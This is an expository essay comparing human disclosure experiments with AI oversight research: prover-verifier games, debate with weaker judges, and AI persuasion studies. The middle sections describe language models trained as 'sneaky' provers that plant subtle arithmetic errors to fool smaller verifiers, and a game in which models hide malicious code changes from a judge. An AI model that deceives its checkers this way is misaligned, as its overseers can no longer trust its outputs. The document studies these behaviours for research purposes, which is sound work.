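In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), pairs of people played a game in which a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender. The sender chose how many numbers his report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer filled it with random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. She earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. The sender couldn't lie about a 3, but he could report it as either a single 3 or twenty numbers that the receiver had to add up.

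If long reports leave receivers uncertain enough, only a sender with the lowest number has any reason to use one. This follows from the unravelling argument that Milgrom applied to salesmen.

The 294 players behaved differently. Over 30 rounds, senders put more than five numbers in 57 percent of their reports. Senders with a 1 used at least 15 numbers 73 percent of the time, while those with a 10 used five or fewer 80 percent of the time. But senders with a 4 or a 5 also used at least 15 numbers about 44 percent of the time. The table shows how receivers did with reports of three lengths.

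| Numbers in the report | Reports | Average secret number | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,259 | 7.50 | 7.47 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 263 | 5.54 | 5.39 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1,103 | 3.46 | 4.11 | 1.28 |

Guesses about the longest reports were 0.66 too high on average. The time limit explains part of this, since nearly 10 percent of receivers ran out of time on these reports and the computer then guessed for them at random. Without those cases, the guesses were 0.48 too high.

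The receivers guessed too high on average, which benefited the senders. Rational receivers would make mistakes too, but Bayes plausibility implies that their errors should roughly cancel out. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, a sender whose number was 2 earned 71 percent more than if receivers had known it. Receivers improved only a little with experience, even though both players saw the true number after every round. For reports of at least 15 numbers, the average error fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten.

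### Naivety and overconfidence

A receiver may guess too high because she is naive and doesn't realise that senders use long reports to hide low numbers. Or she may realise this but trust her own arithmetic too much. Suppose she hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7. Senders with a 7 rarely send such long reports, so she should suspect that she made a mistake and the true number is lower, but an overconfident receiver guesses 7 anyway.

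Jin and colleagues measured naivety by asking players, after the last round, what the average secret number had been when reports contained 16 to 20 numbers. The true average was 3.6. The players' average answer was 2.5, and only 12.6 percent answered too high. Most players therefore knew that a long report suggested a low secret number. Yet when they received such reports during the game, their average guess was 4.2.

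To measure overconfidence, the researchers gave 160 of the players four sums of twenty numbers each and asked how many they thought they had got right. About 34 percent overestimated their score.

Jin and colleagues then modelled a receiver who knows how often a long report comes from each secret number, makes arithmetic errors at the rate measured in the test, and updates by Bayes' rule. They added naivety and overconfidence at the measured rates, without adjusting those rates to fit the guesses. The table shows how far the average guess exceeded the secret number.

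| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with arithmetic errors only | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| With naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| With overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| With both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

Adding overconfidence to the model brings its predictions much closer to the actual guesses, and adding naivety as well makes almost no difference. But the comparison may exaggerate the role of overconfidence, because the basic model gives every receiver the group's average error rate. About 64 percent of the people tested got at least three of the four sums right, so they had good reason to trust their arithmetic. The players also had no financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately.

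In an earlier abstract, Jin and colleagues attributed the success of complex reports to overconfidence alone, but in the version published in *Management Science* in 2022, they say that either naivety or overconfidence could be responsible.

The sender's advantage in this game came largely from the receiver's limited ability to calculate. The sender knew the secret number, but his report also contained it. He couldn't use rhetoric because the computer chose the numbers, and he didn't need to calculate anything himself.

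### Small models that check large ones

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied a similar gap between language models. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was told to be helpful, and with wrong solutions when it was told to be "sneaky". They then trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds and repeated the process.

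In an early round, one sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later errors were subtler. In a problem about painting an apartment, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the two flatmates bought four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that error.

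Verifiers became harder to fool as training went on, and larger ones resisted better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training computation, new sneaky provers could not learn to fool it after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. When it had a thousandth, some still succeeded until the fourth round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

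The researchers also tested whether people could check the solutions. In the main experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, people found its later solutions harder to judge. When they trained it against a small verifier, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, but this prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

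People also became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The prover and verifier saw the same problems, so the prover's advantage came from greater capability, not private information. But a model trained with more computation also tends to know more and write better, and this prover had been trained to convince this particular verifier.

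### Debates with weaker judges

The human debates of 2019 and 2020 mixed the effects of a gap in physics knowledge with those of any difference in skill at arguing. Many later experiments with language models instead withhold a document from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual design, which uses QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Both debaters read a text and argue for opposing answers, and the judge sees only the debate transcript.

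Khan and colleagues used this set of questions in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). According to Kirchner and colleagues, Khan's team trained models only to be persuasive, without showing them correct answers, and the resulting debates helped both people and weaker models judge more accurately. The debaters relied mainly on verified quotations from the text. The result is therefore encouraging for a judge who lacks the document, but it is little evidence about one who has it and can't work out what it implies.

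*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of both sides more systematically, using a debate design based on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024). The study tested 13 models, from one with 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, as debaters and as judges. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see the source article, if there was one. The study measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare pairs of answers. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 400 points higher should win about 91 percent of comparisons.

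On three of the four sets of questions, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. On the fourth, ability made little difference on either side. In these experiments, accuracy depended mainly on the judge's ability, not on the gap in ability between debater and judge. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters, because a stronger model makes both the honest and the dishonest side more persuasive. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if only the dishonest debater became stronger. The experiment also used only 20 questions from each set.

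Engels and colleagues estimate that a judge would decide correctly 51.7 percent of the time if the debaters' general rating were 400 points higher than the judge's, compared with 50 percent by chance. They extrapolated this figure from fitted lines, because the strongest model they used was only 274 points above the weakest.

In another of their games, the judge saw the whole document, a computer program with its comments removed, in which another model had hidden a malicious change. The judge's task resembles the mortgage buyer's. Stronger attackers did better, but only because more of their changes worked as intended. Among the changes that worked, those made by stronger attackers were no more likely to get past the judge. Engels and colleagues note that people could often see these changes easily, so the task may have been too simple for a stronger attacker to have an advantage.

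Other studies also suggest that a wider gap doesn't always help the stronger side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judged claims about Covid and climate change. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, both judges became much less accurate, but strong and weak advisers swayed Qwen equally. Debate made both judges' accuracy steadier, but GPT-4o's still depended on which debater spoke first.

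A very weak judge may fail simply because it struggles with long texts and instructions. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models judged debates among the same four debaters. Six ranked the debaters identically, but the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could hardly tell them apart, which the researchers attribute to this difficulty. The experiment measured whether the judges agreed about who argued best, not whether they chose correct answers.

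By 2026, researchers were using much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated before human judges and model judges ranging from GPT-5.2 to Gemma-3-4B. The researchers consider the capability gap between debaters and judges largest for people and small open models, yet people benefited from debate in a way that weaker models did not, so the size of the gap alone can't explain who benefits. They deliberately used a broad measure of capability that includes persuasiveness, so the gap reflects both reasoning and rhetorical skill.

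*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges. In some of its debates, gpt-oss-120B argues about programming-contest problems and the smaller gpt-oss-20B judges. The judge can rule that both debaters are wrong, unlike in debates where one side is assigned the correct answer. A contest problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, so the stronger model's advantage more likely comes from greater capability than from private information.

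### AI systems against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion on questions with no correct answer. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments.

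The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise with the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a conversation about something else.

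| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a separate experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

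The AI systems could write much more than the debaters in the same time. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested AI systems limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Under these limits, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

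This is good evidence that the lead depended on how much the systems could write and how fast, rather than on a better style of argument. It doesn't show which of the two mattered more, because the researchers limited both together. They think the systems won by supplying more information. The coaching results alone give this explanation little support. After coaching, the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. However, that was an increase of only about 1.6 claims.

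Writing faster is a computational advantage for the sender, but it differs from the mortgage seller's or the lottery operator's because the experiment didn't require the receiver to do a calculation that was beyond her. The AI systems' lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), but knowing less isn't the same as having less computing power. The shift in opinion also doesn't show that anyone was misled.

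### Isolating the computational gap

To measure the effect of computation alone, researchers would give both sides the same documents and ask a question whose answer follows from them. They would fix the wording and length of the messages, or have a program write them, so that eloquence could not help the sender. Receivers in every group would know the same things about the sender's motives. The groups would differ only in how much the sender could calculate before choosing a message, or how much the receiver could calculate before deciding. Some receivers would also get no message, to show whether an unreadable message is worse than none.

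Of the experiments described here, *Complex Disclosure* comes closest to isolating the receiver's difficulty with computation. Its main game still mixes that difficulty with strategy, because the sender chooses the length of the report, which is itself a clue to the total. In a follow-up test without a sender, Jin and colleagues gave 70 players further sums of twenty numbers and told them how often each total would occur. These frequencies matched those of the totals behind complex reports in the same session.

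Players without a sender answered 0.95 too high on average when the correct total was 1, compared with 1.33 in the game, and 0.82 too high when it was 2, compared with 1.27. The differences aren't statistically significant, but the test had too few answers to rule out a real effect. If the averages are taken at face value, about two thirds of the error remained even though there was no sender to be naive about. Some of the error was unavoidable, because totals ranged from 1 to 10 and a wrong answer to a sum of 1 could only be too high.

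Jin and colleagues also suggest selling receivers a calculator that adds up the numbers. Receivers who overrate their arithmetic would probably offer less for it than it is worth to them. Giving the calculator to a random half of the receivers would be a more direct test, because it would change only how much they could calculate.

Researchers could use the same language model on both sides and let one side reason more before it answers. Kirchner and colleagues instead changed the size of the verifier, which also changes what it knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Kenton and colleagues for a gap between models that can write out their reasoning and models that can't. If the models are otherwise the same, they differ only in computation.

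A receiver with modest help could do all these tasks easily, so they don't test what happens when the calculation is infeasible, as the theory requires. An experiment with the factoring contract could test this. One group of buyers would see the 1,000-digit number and know that the seller chose its two prime factors, and another group would also see the factors. Sellers would not know which group a buyer was in. Buyers with the factors could read off what the contract pays, so any extra profit that sellers made from buyers without them would come from the gap in computing power. The bids would also show whether buyers who can't do the calculation understand what the seller can do with his choice of primes.
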